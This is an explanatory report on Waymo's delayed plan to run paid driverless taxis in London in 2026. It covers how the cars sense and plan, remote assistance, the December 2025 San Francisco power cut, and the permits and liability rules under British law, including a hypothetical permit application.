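# Waymo's plan for paid driverless taxis in London in 2026

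## What did Waymo announce in January 2026?

Waymo is an American company that develops self-driving cars and runs them as taxis, and is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. On 28 January 2026, at an event in the London Transport Museum, it said it planned to run a pilot in London in April and offer paid driverless rides to the public between September and the end of the year. The timetable slipped, and by mid-September no operator had permission to sell such rides in London, as Popa reported in *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas, its fourth new US city* (2026). Kersley had already concluded in *Why driverless taxis aren’t coming to London this year* (2026) that they would not start in 2026.

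### The company

Waymo began in January 2009 as a project inside Google. Some of its first engineers had built Stanford University's entries for the self-driving races that DARPA, the US military's research agency, held in 2005 and 2007. In December 2016 the project took the name Waymo and became a separate company under Alphabet. In October 2020, in Phoenix, Arizona, it became the first company to offer the general public rides without a person supervising the car from the front seat.

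A robotaxi is a car that a passenger hires through an app and that drives itself for the whole trip. The "Waymo Driver" is Waymo's name for the sensors, computers and software that drive the car.

Waymo was selling rides in five American cities when it first announced its London plans in October 2025. By the museum event it was operating in six: San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Austin, Atlanta and Miami. Service in Miami had only just begun, covering an initial 60 square miles, according to The Independent's *Waymo announces ambitious timeline for London launch of its driverless taxis*. Waymo had around 1,000 cars in San Francisco and the Bay Area and 700 in Los Angeles, according to *Driverless cars are coming to London 'this year'* (2026), a Sky News report on Coast FM's website.

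The company has grown quickly since. On 31 March 2026 Waymo said it was operating in 10 cities and providing more than half a million trips a week, and by mid-September it was in 15 cities. The fleet reached 3,871 cars in June. Total trips have passed 20 million, according to Popa, compared with the ten million paid rides Waymo advertised in October 2025. In September Waymo still gave its weekly figure as over half a million trips. That is only a minimum, so outsiders cannot tell from it how much business the new cities have added.

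Alphabet and outside investors are paying for the expansion. In February 2026, days after the London event, Waymo raised $16 billion at a valuation of $126 billion. Alphabet reportedly supplied $13 billion of the money raised. Hong reported in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (2026) that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo took in $372 million and lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

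### Who sits in the driver's seat

Much of the confusion about London comes from loose use of the word "driverless". A person can drive a Waymo car while its sensors record the streets. The Waymo Driver can also drive the car while a trained safety driver sits in the driver's seat, watches the system and takes over if it goes wrong. The car is driverless only when the Waymo Driver is driving and the driver's seat is empty.

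A safety driver can catch the software's mistakes before they hurt anyone, but has to be paid for every hour the car is on the road, so a taxi company that uses safety drivers has not yet saved the cost of a driver. Removing them can take a long time. Waymo opened its commercial service in Phoenix in December 2018 with safety drivers on some rides, and nearly two years passed before the general public could ride without them.

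In January 2026 humans were driving Waymo's roughly 24 London cars to map the streets and collect data, Coast FM reported. Tests with a safety driver would come next, followed by driverless rides. Other accounts did not clearly separate these stages. Stonham (2026), in *Uber and Lyft join Waymo in starting Robotaxi services in London*, wrote on 9 January that Londoners had seen driverless cars on their streets for the first time. Hürriyet Daily News' *Waymo gears up to launch robotaxis in London this year* said the mapping cars had a safety driver, which makes it sound as if the software was already driving. Waymo announced the move to automated driving, with what it calls trained specialists behind the wheel, only after the January event.

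### The October statement and the January timetable

Waymo announced its plan on 15 October 2025. It wrote on its website that it intended to offer rides in London in 2026 "with no human behind the wheel", without naming a month, and that it still needed permissions. Waymo planned to begin testing with a small fleet and safety drivers across about 100 square miles (259 square kilometres), according to newmobility.news' *Waymo to launch self-driving taxis in London in 2026* (2025).

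A launch in 2026 depended on a government scheme for small pilots with passengers, because the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (the AV Act), the law on self-driving vehicles in Great Britain, was not due to take full effect until the second half of 2027. Mathews explained in *Waymo says it will expand to Europe next year with London launch* (2025) that the government had brought the scheme forward to spring 2026. Heidi Alexander, the transport secretary, linked Waymo's plan to the scheme in a statement that the company published alongside its own.

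At the museum event, Waymo narrowed its timetable to specific months. It would launch a pilot service in April and aimed to open fully to the public as soon as September, according to Road Safety GB's *Waymo aims for September launch for driverless taxis* (2026). This is close to a first-hand account, since the organisation's executive director, James Gibson, attended the event. It is also friendly to Waymo, as Gibson had endorsed the London plan in the company's October post.

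Other reports gave the fourth quarter as the launch date. The Independent reported that Ben Loewenstein, Waymo's head of policy and government affairs for the UK and Europe, told a London briefing that the company intended to launch by then. Coast FM also gave "Q4", which it took to mean the last few months of the year. September is in the third quarter, so these dates differ. Turner reconciles them in *Driverless Cars Could Be on London Roads by September*, reporting that Waymo expected full operations by the end of 2026 and was hoping for September. On that reading, September was the best case and the fourth quarter was the target. Some of the press made this hope sound like a commitment. Auto Express' *Look out London* opened by saying Google was "set to launch" by September and only afterwards explained that Waymo hoped to do so. Waymo spokesman Ethan Teicher gave the vaguest date, telling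 Sky News that the company intended to open to riders "later this year".

The meaning of "pilot" was even less clear, since a pilot service carries people but pilot testing may not. Road Safety GB described a pilot service, while Auto Express described pilot testing. eWeek's *Waymo's Driverless Taxis Could Hit London Streets Later This Year* (2026) placed a pilot phase in April and paying passengers later in the year. Looking back in September, Popa called it a passenger pilot.

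The government's timetable suggests, but does not prove, that the April pilot meant tests with a safety driver, although readers of the January headlines could easily have expected to hail a driverless taxi by Easter. In October, the government's passenger pilots were due in spring. By late January, ministers were reportedly planning to change the rules for driverless taxis in the second half of 2026, with no date given. If Waymo needed that change, April would have been months too early for a driverless pilot with passengers. Tests with a safety driver were the next stage in Waymo's own sequence and could go ahead under the government's existing code of practice.

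Every date also depended on government approval:

- **New rules.** The government had to update the regulations under the AV Act before a driverless service could operate legally, as IET's *Waymo’s driverless robotaxis will hit London streets later this year* set out.
- **Safety tests.** The cars had to prove at least as safe as competent and careful human drivers, Hürriyet Daily News reported.
- **Security.** Ministers wanted protection against hacking and other cyber threats, according to eWeek.

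Waymo has since said on its London page that the permit it needs requires the consent of Transport for London (TfL), the capital's transport authority, as well as national approval.

### What the first service would look like

The London cars are electric Jaguar I-Paces with the steering wheel on the left, because Waymo had equipped them for its American fleet. In January they were operating in 19 of London's 32 boroughs. Waymo's list extends from Ealing in the west to Redbridge and Barking and Dagenham in the east, and also includes the City of London, which is not a borough.

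That was the area for mapping and testing. The service area, the mapped zone in which a robotaxi may carry passengers, would be much smaller at first. Teicher confirmed that Waymo would start small and expand, but did not say where it would start. eWeek reported that airport trips would not be available at first, although Waymo has since listed the city's airports among the places Londoners have told it they want to go. The company described its fares as "competitive" but "premium", with higher prices at busy times.

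Passengers would book through the Waymo app, whereas in Austin and Atlanta they hail Waymo's cars through Uber. In London, Uber is a competitor that plans to offer its own driverless taxis using technology from Wayve, a British start-up.

Waymo named two partners. Moove, which manages vehicle fleets, would handle operations such as charging infrastructure and cleaning, as it already did in Phoenix and Miami, Mathews reported. Jaguar Land Rover, the British carmaker, supplies the I-Pace and has worked with Waymo since 2018. In Las Vegas, Denver and San Diego, most of Waymo's cars are now Ojais, four-passenger electric vans from the Chinese manufacturer Zeekr that are newer to the fleet than the I-Pace. Waymo already had engineering teams in London and Oxford, which work on simulated driving, before it had cars in Britain.

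### The government's response

Lilian Greenwood, the minister for local transport, welcomed the plan. Coast FM reported that she told Waymo the government was "delighted that you chose London as your first European city" and said ministers were "accelerating towards automated vehicles operating on our streets" without cutting corners. Road Safety GB quoted her promising support for Waymo and other operators through the passenger pilots and new regulations.

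Ministers had an economic reason for their enthusiasm. The government estimated that the self-driving industry as a whole could add up to £42 billion to the British economy and create 38,000 jobs by 2035. Ministers were also backing a company whose cars US safety agencies were investigating at the time. Greenwood expressed support but gave no date for the new rules, and Waymo could not keep to its timetable without one.

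### Tokyo first, on paper

London was to be Waymo's second city outside the United States, after Tokyo, where tests on public roads began in April 2025. Waymo was not yet running a taxi service in Tokyo, though Coast FM's report could give that impression by mentioning it alongside the American cities where Waymo had operated. In September 2026 the Tokyo cars still had drivers from Nihon Kotsu, a local taxi company, on board for trials in seven of the city's wards, according to News On Japan's *Japan Aims to Launch First Fully Driverless Taxis in 2027*.

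In Tokyo, Waymo plans to carry its first public riders without a driver in 2027, if national and local authorities approve, and to expand gradually to around 100 cars. Waymo's *Opening our doors to Tokyo riders in 2027* names Nihon Kotsu and the taxi app GO as its partners. The headline of *Toyota, Waymo to Start Driverless Taxi Operations in Japan* (2026) shows that driverless taxis in Japan were still a plan at the end of October, now with the carmaker Toyota involved.

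Waymo's commercial service has not opened in London either. At the end of November 2026, Waymo's London page said the company was not yet offering commercial rides and gave no launch date.

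## How does a Waymo car drive without a person?

A Waymo car measures its surroundings with several kinds of sensor, finds its position on a detailed map, predicts what nearby people and vehicles will do, and steers, brakes or accelerates. Computers inside the car repeat this cycle many times a second. Staff in distant offices can respond to the software's requests for guidance, but they do not drive the car.

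A Waymo car might be approaching a zebra crossing on a London street at the 20 mph limit, while a van parked on the left, just short of the crossing, hides a woman walking towards the kerb. Drivers in Britain must give way to anyone already on a zebra crossing, and under the Highway Code they should also give way to people waiting at one. At 20 mph, the car covers about nine metres a second. A human driver at that speed typically needs 12 metres to stop, and travels the first six before touching the brake.

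### What each sensor measures

Cameras record colour and fine detail, such as the stripes on the road, the flashing amber beacons at either end of the crossing, and signs and traffic lights elsewhere. They are less useful for measuring distance, which the software has to estimate from the image, and dirt or heavy rain can spoil the picture.

Lidar measures distance directly by timing the echoes of laser pulses. An echo from a person 30 metres away returns in 200 billionths of a second. Together the echoes form a three-dimensional picture, called a point cloud, that shows the person's position and outline by day or night. Waymo (2026) says the short-range lidars in its newest hardware add accurate distances to the camera images, which matters when the car passes close to pedestrians or an opening van door.

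Radar sends out radio waves and picks up their echoes. The frequency of the echo shifts when an object moves towards or away from the car, so radar measures speed as well as distance. It also works in rain, snow and darkness. Microphones pick up sirens. According to Waymo, they can often identify the direction of a siren before any other sensor detects the vehicle, so a car waiting at the crossing could detect an ambulance approaching from behind.

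A van blocks the view of cameras and lidar just as it blocks a driver's. Sensors near the front of the car can see past the van a little sooner than someone sitting two metres further back. For a moment, though, the car may have no measurement of the woman, so it has to slow down in case somebody is there.

The London cars carry the fifth generation of this hardware, which Awan (2026) identifies in a photo caption in *Waymo tests robotaxis with a safety driver in London*. The electric-vehicle site Electrek also links the fifth generation to the Jaguar I-Pace. The sixth generation has 13 cameras instead of 29 and four lidars instead of five, and both generations have six radars. Waymo says it could use fewer cameras because the new ones have 17-megapixel sensors, and that the new system costs less and copes better with severe winter weather. When Waymo (2024) first presented the sixth generation,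 it gave the range as up to 500 metres.

London is therefore getting Waymo's older equipment, which has a longer record. The sixth generation began driving without safety drivers only in February 2026, and by then Waymo's cars had covered nearly 200 million driverless miles. Waymo first installed it in the Ojai van. In July, Waymo (2026) was still testing it with safety drivers in a second vehicle, the Hyundai Ioniq 5, so a new model of car needs new tests even when the sensors and software are the same.

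### From the map to the brakes

Satellite positioning can be wrong by several metres, which on a London street could place the car in the opposite lane or on the pavement. Waymo's cars correct for this by comparing what their sensors detect with the company's own detailed map, according to Automotive Dive. If the lidar detects a kerb, a lamp post and the corner of a building at certain distances, only one position on the map fits.

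This kind of map can also include the layout of lanes, junctions and crossings. The software can then account for the zebra crossing before the cameras can see it clearly, and treat the pavement behind the van as a likely place for a pedestrian. The car depends on its sensors to detect what the map cannot show, such as the van itself or roadworks that began this morning.

Once the woman comes into view, the software has to predict what she will do next. Self-driving systems generally assign a probability to each of several possible actions. She may walk straight onto the crossing, stop at the kerb to check the traffic, or turn and walk round to the van's door. The probabilities depend on her speed, her direction and the way her body is facing. They also depend on what the car does, since people are more likely to step out when they see a car slowing down.

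The software then compares paths the car could take. The car can keep its speed only if she is almost certain to stay on the pavement. Swerving round her would put it in the path of oncoming traffic. Braking gently and early adds a second or two to the journey and leaves room to stop whatever she does, so it is the obvious choice at a zebra crossing. If she stops and waves the car on, the software takes that into account when it next compares paths. The hard part is being cautious enough without braking for everyone who walks near a kerb, because a taxi that did so would barely move along a London high street.

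Equipment can also fail on the way to the crossing. If mud blocks a camera, lidar and radar still cover the same area. The car has backup steering and brakes, so one broken part should not leave it out of control. When the software cannot continue the trip safely, it looks for a suitable place to pull over, which here would be beyond the crossing. Engineers call being safely stopped a "minimal risk condition". It protects the people in the car better than the traffic behind, as events in San Francisco showed in December 2025.

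### Training and simulation

Engineers cannot write a rule for every pedestrian and every van, so they rely on neural networks, programs that adjust their internal settings until their output matches a large set of examples. Recorded driving is useful for this because it also contains the correct answers, such as whether someone approaching a kerb crossed a few seconds later.

Recordings contain few examples of the rarest and most dangerous events, so Waymo also runs its driving software on simulated streets, where it says the software has driven billions of miles. In February 2026, Waymo introduced the Waymo World Model, which generates such scenes (Waymo, 2026). It is based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind system that learned to produce interactive three-dimensional worlds from a very large collection of videos. Waymo trained it further to produce lidar data as well as camera images, so the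 driving software receives the kind of input it would get on a real road.

Engineers can change a simulated scene in several ways. Starting from a recorded drive past the parked van, they could:

- **Change the driving.** The car arrives faster, or takes a different line, and the model generates what its sensors would have picked up.
- **Change the layout.** A child steps out instead of an adult, or a second van hides the other end of the crossing.
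- **Change the description.** An engineer types a request for night or rain, and the model redraws the scene.

Older methods rebuild a scene from recorded images, which degrade when the simulated car strays too far from the original route. Waymo says its model avoids this because it can generate views the cameras never recorded. The model can also turn ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation, which would let Waymo use footage of streets where its own cars have never driven.

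The model's ability to invent scenes is also a weakness. If simulated pedestrians hesitate at zebra crossings more than Londoners do, the software can pass every test and still brake too late on a real street. Waymo's demonstrations included a tornado, an elephant and a pedestrian dressed as a dinosaur, but the company published no benchmark results or independent evaluations with them, as The Decoder pointed out. The demonstrations show that the model can generate strange scenes, but the announcement contains no evidence on whether practising in them makes the cars safer.

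Waymo tests each new software release and says the system goes through a formal safety review, with published acceptance criteria, before it drives on public roads (Waymo, 2026). The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported in August that the cars kept running into situations they were not prepared for as the company expanded. By mid-November, Waymo had temporarily taken its driverless cars off US motorways after a series of incidents, according to Robinson's *Waymo takes autonomous taxis off US motorways* (2026).

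### What remote staff can do

When the software's confidence is low, it can send a question to a person. Waymo calls this remote assistance and described it most fully in a letter of 17 February 2026 to Edward Markey, a US senator who was investigating the practice. In the letter Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, wrote that staff wait in a pool until they receive a request from one car, answer it and return to the pool, rather than watching the cars continuously. Some requests are to check whether the car is clean or a passenger is still inside. For others, staff look at the scene and suggest a path round an obstacle.

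They cannot steer, brake or accelerate, and the software can reject their suggestions. McNamara described one exception, in which specially trained staff in the United States can prompt a car that has stopped on a fast road to move onto the hard shoulder at 2 mph. Nobody had used this tool outside training when he wrote.

Remote staff could not respond in time to help the woman at the crossing. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that a signal typically takes 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and the company's American centres, and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. At 20 mph, the car travels about two metres during the longer delay. A complete answer takes seconds, and in three seconds the car would travel 27 metres, more than twice its normal stopping distance. Remote assistance suits slower problems. If the van had broken down across the lane and a police officer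 were directing traffic round it, a remote worker could tell the software what the officer meant.

In February, about 70 of these staff were on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. Half worked in Arizona and Michigan and half in two cities in the Philippines. A senior team based only in the United States handles collisions and dealings with the police. Waymo told Markey that it would keep a mix of local and international staff as it expanded abroad.

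Waymo has not disclosed how often its cars request help. McNamara said the rate per mile had fallen and that the software resolves the vast majority of requests before anyone replies, but he withheld the figures as trade secrets. All seven companies that Markey questioned refused to say how often their cars request help, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

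Waymo was providing 400,000 trips a week with 70 people on duty, or about 34 trips an hour for each person. Seventy people could not have supervised 3,000 cars, so the claim that they are not secretly driving is credible. But they would have had well over a minute for each trip, enough to give brief help on most journeys. What Waymo has disclosed is consistent with their helping on most journeys or on very few.

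Markey's report also questions how reliably the cars reject bad advice. It cites a finding by the NTSB, the US accident investigator, that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote worker gave it incorrect information. The software's ability to reject bad advice is therefore not a complete safeguard, although one case does not show how often it fails. Markey asked NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, to investigate remote assistance across the industry, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

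### When many cars ask at once: the San Francisco power cut

A pool of 70 people works as long as the cars have problems at different times. On Saturday 20 December 2025, hundreds of cars had the same problem at once when traffic lights went dark across San Francisco. Fortune (2025) reported that a fire at an electricity substation had cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses.

Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop, an American arrangement in which every driver stops and then goes in order of arrival. On that Saturday they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Sometimes, though, the software requested confirmation from a person that it was safe to go, a precaution Waymo had introduced when its fleet was much smaller.

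Waymo (2026) gave the timing in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxis in the state. The first traffic lights failed at about noon, and the cars coped for several hours. At around 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above normal and staff fell behind. Cars waiting for an answer stayed where they were, some at junctions, and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 pm.

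That did not clear the streets. The city received most of its reports between 6 pm and 8 pm, according to SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which was also submitted on behalf of the fire, police and emergency departments. It describes an ambulance that set out at 5.14 pm, met a disabled Waymo car on the way and arrived 40 minutes late. Another Waymo blocked a fire crew on its way to an active fire, and firefighters at the burning substation had to move one before more engines could get in. Stationary Waymo cars also delayed public transport vehicles in seven reported incidents, including one delay of 41 minutes.

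Waymo's telephone line for emergency services was also overwhelmed. Dispatchers called it 31 times that afternoon and evening and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One was on hold for most of a 53-minute call. The mayor eventually contacted the company himself. He had also stepped in the previous June, when five calls from dispatchers produced no effective response.

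It is hard to say how many cars caused trouble. Waymo counted 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 pm, and 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, but those stops include cars stuck in ordinary traffic. The city identified 42 separate incidents, compared with six on the previous Saturday, but busy staff and drivers did not report everything they saw. The firmest figure comes from the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), which says people had to retrieve at least 63 cars that could not leave by themselves. The location and length of each stop would settle much of the disagreement over the count, but the city cannot see these details because Waymo reports them to the state in confidence.

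Waymo's two accounts of remote assistance do not fit together easily. In its letter to Markey, Waymo describes advice that a car can ignore. In its California filing, it says that cars unsure about a dark signal wait until a person has answered, which makes the advice work much like permission. Staff were not driving the cars that evening, but some cars would not move until staff answered.

Waymo apologised at a public hearing and has changed the system. A sudden rise in requests from cars about dark traffic lights now sets off an alert, and the company can mark a whole district as being without power so that cars there send fewer requests. These changes address the type of request that caused the backlog, but an earthquake or a flood could trigger a different type across the fleet. The power cut also knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in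 emergencies* (2025). Waymo says a car that loses its connection can still drive on and find a place to park, which is harder when the streets are already full. Missy Cummings of George Mason University said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the episode showed a need to regulate how companies use remote staff.

### Teaching the car a new city

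Waymo prepares for a new city in stages. In London, it tested the cars on a closed course while trained local drivers covered tens of thousands of miles by hand. It used those miles to build a simulated London, where it trained the software. On 14 April 2026, Waymo announced the start of tests with a safety driver in *From the road* (2026). Each time the safety driver takes over, engineers can examine what happened and then repeat it in simulation. In the United States, Waymo has also carried employees and their guests in new driverless vehicles before opening them to the public.

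Wayve, Uber's partner in London, doesn't use detailed maps. A single neural network takes in mainly camera images and produces the driving commands, with no separately engineered stages for perception, prediction and planning. In 2025 Wayve tested it in more than 500 cities without programming it for any of them. Wayve doesn't have to pay for maps or update them when a council moves a crossing, and it can sell the system to carmakers whose customers drive everywhere. Waymo's approach costs more in each city, but its map can show the car the zebra crossing while the van still hides it, lidar measures the distance to the woman directly, and engineers can more easily trace a mistake to one part of the system. Waymo also has the stronger evidence so far, having driven 270 million autonomous miles by September 2026. When Uber's service with Wayve opened in London that month, the cars still had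 people behind the wheel, according to CBS News' *Uber robotaxis hit London's streets, but with humans still behind the wheel* (2026).

Waymo has to adjust much of what its software learned in America for Britain. Traffic keeps left, so oncoming vehicles pass on the right, and right turns, rather than left turns, cross their path. Waymo has some experience of this from Tokyo, where traffic also keeps left. The Jaguars are left-hand drive, which makes little difference to the software because the sensors cover every side of the car. It matters more while the car has a safety driver, who sits next to the kerb and has a poor view of oncoming traffic when the car pulls out round a parked van.

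Roundabouts and narrow streets require more judgement. At a roundabout the car has to give way to traffic from the right and pick a gap, and if it is too cautious it may never enter a busy one. On many residential streets, parked cars leave a single lane for traffic in both directions. Drivers settle who goes first with a flash of the headlights or a wave, and sometimes one of them reverses. Waymo says scenes such as negotiating a narrow lane are hard to simulate, because they take a long time to play out and the generated picture tends to deteriorate.

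Pedestrians are less predictable too. The Irish Times' *Driverless robotaxis try their luck on London's narrow streets* (2026) lists "jaywalking pedestrians" among the difficulties, but Britain has no general offence of jaywalking, and Londoners may cross most roads anywhere. The software cannot assume that people will step out only at zebra crossings. Waymo's April post gave no results for any of these conditions.

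When a power cut disables traffic lights in Britain, drivers should treat the junction as an unmarked one, where nobody has priority, and proceed with great care, according to the Highway Code. Britain does not use the American four-way stop, so Waymo's London cars will need a different procedure for failed lights. The remote staff who respond to the cars' requests for guidance will have to know it, wherever they work.

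## What does British law require of a driverless taxi?

A company can test a self-driving car in London without a special permit if a safety driver is present. It can sell rides in the same car if a licensed private hire driver sits at the wheel. To sell rides with the driver's seat empty, it needs in practice an Automated Passenger Services (APS) permit, which the government cannot grant for a taxi-like service in London without the consent of Transport for London (TfL).

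Parliament created the permit in the AV Act, which became law in May 2024. Much of the Act has yet to take effect, and the government plans to bring in the rest in the second half of 2027. Until then, a driverless pilot relies on two older laws as well as the permit.

### Testing, private hire and the permit

Waymo's London cars have been driving themselves with safety drivers since April. Tests like these are covered by a government code of practice, first published in 2019. A company can test on public roads without applying for a permit if it obeys existing traffic law, according to *Automated passenger services permitting in London*, a letter from the Department for Transport (DfT) to the London Assembly (Connick, 2026). The car must be roadworthy and insured, and someone with the right driving licence must be ready to take control. Under the code, companies should also train these people,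 record data and write a safety case, which is a documented argument that the trial is safe. The code is not legally binding, but a court can consider whether a company followed it. Companies are encouraged to work with TfL and the emergency services but do not need their permission.

The driver or operator who is ready to take over can be "in or out of the vehicle", according to the government's guidance for local authorities, *Automated passenger service permits* (2026). A company whose staff can drive by remote control could therefore test with an empty driver's seat. Waymo's remote staff advise the software and cannot steer or brake, so they would not count as that driver or operator.

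The code does not entitle anyone to run a taxi service, but a company can run one using private hire vehicles, which are licensed cars that passengers book in advance, such as Ubers. TfL licenses the operator, the car and the driver. Even if software does nearly all the driving, the car is still legally a private hire vehicle, and the licensed driver is as responsible for the driving as anyone else at the wheel would be.

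Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, an APS permit can cover a vehicle designed to drive itself or one in a trial that aims to develop such vehicles, so a company can hold a permit while it still uses safety drivers. Taxi and private hire law does not apply to a service with a permit, but DfT still expects a safety driver on a taxi-like service to hold a taxi or private hire driver's licence, though not necessarily one from London. The company also needs TfL's agreement, whether or not it uses safety drivers.

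The government says the old licensing routes are available for a car with nobody at the wheel but could be "difficult and cumbersome". Private hire law assumes there is a driver to license.

### The standard in the AV Act

The full regime begins with the AV Act's self-driving test. A car passes if it can travel autonomously, safely and legally. It travels autonomously if equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the car or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately, so a car that needs a safety driver fails. Waymo's remote assistance is probably compatible with the test because staff wait for questions instead of watching the road.

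The Act defines "safely" only as meeting an acceptably safe standard. The transport secretary must set out how to judge this in a statement of safety principles, and both Houses of Parliament must approve the first version. The principles must aim for self-driving cars that are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. They must also aim for safer roads in Great Britain overall, though roads might not get safer if the cars drove well but added a lot of traffic.

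A careful and competent driver is a higher standard than an average one. National crash figures count crashes involving drivers who were drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, so a robotaxi could crash less often than the average driver and still be less safe than a careful and competent one.

If a car passes, the transport secretary can authorise it for particular places and conditions. A car might qualify for inner London streets but not motorways, or for rain but not snow. Each authorised car must have a company responsible for how it drives, and the Act calls this company an authorised self-driving entity. The company will usually be the manufacturer or the software developer, and it needs a good reputation, sound finances and technical ability.

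A car that travels with nobody in charge also needs a licensed operator. The operator must notice and deal with problems during the journey, such as a breakdown or a car stopped across a junction. One company can do both jobs. The Act also provides for government inspectors to investigate incidents without assigning blame, much as the NTSB does in the United States.

### How a pilot can be lawful before 2027

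None of those provisions on authorisation, company responsibility, operators or inspectors was in force on 11 June 2026, according to the official text of the Act. The permit scheme had been in force since 15 May, except for a section on civil penalties against permit holders. A few smaller measures had also begun, including a change in January that extended the offence of tampering with a vehicle to cover self-driving equipment and its software. Limits on the terms companies can use to market self-driving vehicles start on 7 January 2027, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*.

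A company that wants to run a driverless pilot now has to get round rules written for cars with drivers. One is a 1986 regulation on leaving motor vehicles unattended. The Department for Transport's guidance for applicants, *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026), gives it as an example of a rule that driverless cars are likely to break.

The transport secretary can exempt the cars by making a vehicle special order under the Road Traffic Act 1988. The cars also have to be listed under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 as able to drive themselves safely in at least some situations, and they need ordinary vehicle approval and registration. A passenger service is also expected to have an automated passenger services (APS) permit. The Department for Transport thinks designs without a driver's seat or manual controls are unlikely to get approval under current rules, but Waymo's Jaguars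 have both.

The differences between the pilot arrangements and the planned regime affect who is responsible as well as which form a company fills in.

| | Driverless pilot now | Full regime planned for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Permission for the car | Special order and listing | Authorisation under the AV Act |
| Source of the safety standard | DfT guidance | Principles approved by Parliament |
| Responsibility for the software | Permit holder and its partners, under the conditions of the order and permit | Authorised self-driving entity |
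| Responsibility during a journey | Permit holder and its partners | Licensed operator |
| APS permit for a passenger service | The dedicated route, with older licences still available in theory | Effectively compulsory |
| Response to traffic offences | Ordinary enforcement by police and councils | Notices and financial penalties for the company |

### Who pays, and who can be prosecuted

Under the 2018 Act, a driverless car's insurer is liable for accidents the car causes while driving itself. A cyclist hit by the car can claim from the insurer without first working out whether a programmer, a sensor supplier or a mechanic made the mistake. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. Before a pilot starts, officials check that the company's policy covers this liability.

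When a safety driver or a private hire driver is at the wheel, the ordinary rules apply. The driver can be prosecuted for careless or dangerous driving, and an injured person claims against the driver's motor insurance. Passengers in a driverless taxi are not responsible for how it drives.

The criminal law will be much tougher on companies once the full regime starts. A company will commit an offence if it gives the government false information that matters to safety, or withholds information that it has to provide. An example would be leaving out of a required report that its engineers know the cars sometimes fail to detect wheelchair users in heavy rain. The person whom the company has named as responsible for the information can also be guilty, as can senior managers who agreed to the offence or knowingly ignored it. These individuals could go to prison for up to five years, or up to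 14 if a car then kills or seriously injures someone because of the danger that the company failed to disclose. A company that took all reasonable precautions has a defence.

The AV Act will also make it an offence to use a car with nobody in control unless it has an authorised self-driving system and a licensed operator. If a car used illegally in this way kills someone, the maximum sentence is life imprisonment.

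None of these offences was in force in June 2026. During the pilots, the police and local authorities will deal with traffic offences in the normal way, which can mean sending a penalty charge notice to the car's registered keeper. That works for parking or bus-lane penalties, but it is harder to see how it would work for dangerous driving, where prosecutors need a driver. Health and safety law and corporate manslaughter law still apply to companies, and the government can pass a permit holder's information to the police or the Health and Safety Executive. But until the remaining provisions come into force, the most direct action regulators can take against a company is to withdraw its permission to operate.

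### One application from first meeting to decision

A hypothetical company, Northbank, has tested its cars in Camden and Islington with safety drivers. It now wants to run 40 driverless taxis there, day and night, which passengers would book through an app.

Northbank could not have applied for an automated passenger services (APS) permit before 15 May 2026, when *The Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations 2026* took effect, so it could not have run a driverless passenger pilot under one in April. A House of Lords committee drew the regulations to the House's special attention on 19 May (UK Parliament, *Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations 2026*, 2026). The regulations cover how long permits last and how the government can suspend them, but leave the handling of applications to guidance, which officials can change without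 going back to Parliament.

Northbank begins by talking to the Vehicle Certification Agency (VCA), the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) and the government's self-driving vehicle unit. All three want to know about the cars, the software, the companies involved and the business plan. Northbank also approaches TfL, the two boroughs and the emergency services.

These talks have no time limit, and they are TfL's best chance to change the plan because it can only say yes or no to the formal request. For example, if TfL is worried about empty cars circling King's Cross between bookings, Northbank can agree during the talks to send them to a depot and write that into its application.

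The Vehicle Certification Agency decides whether the cars are fit to drive themselves. The Department for Transport's applicant guidance requires a system at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, which is almost the wording of the Automated Vehicles Act. Northbank has to make a safety case that the system meets this standard. Officials audit how the company produced its evidence, assess the evidence itself, and do spot checks on roads, on test tracks and in simulation.

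Northbank also has to show officials how it protects its cars from hacking and how it will deal with a power failure at its control centre. Its remote staff may only give advice. San Francisco's power cut showed why the company also has to explain what the cars do when communications are slow or fail.

If the evidence is good enough, the VCA issues the special order on the transport secretary's behalf and recommends the cars for listing. One condition of the order is that Northbank must report certain hardware or software changes before making them. The VCA decides case by case which changes it must report, and those decisions could matter a good deal to a company that updates its software often.

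DVSA, which already monitors lorry and bus operators, assesses Northbank as a taxi company. It can do this while the VCA is still examining the cars. Northbank submits its operating area, finances, insurance, complaints procedure and plans for helping passengers in an emergency. It must also explain how disabled people will book a ride, get in, and get out if something goes wrong. DVSA reads the documents, visits the operation and inspects the cars.

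DVSA also has to be satisfied that Northbank is of good repute. It can consider passenger services the company has run abroad and any permits that regulators have restricted or withdrawn. Waymo's American record is therefore relevant to a British application.

Northbank pays no permit fee. DfT intends to introduce fees later, after a consultation.

DVSA must consult any traffic authorities and emergency services that it thinks the service will substantially affect. For Northbank, these would include the boroughs and TfL, which manages London's main roads. DVSA can respond to their concerns by adding conditions, delaying the permit or refusing it. It does not need their agreement, so it could grant the permit even if Camden objected to the whole plan.

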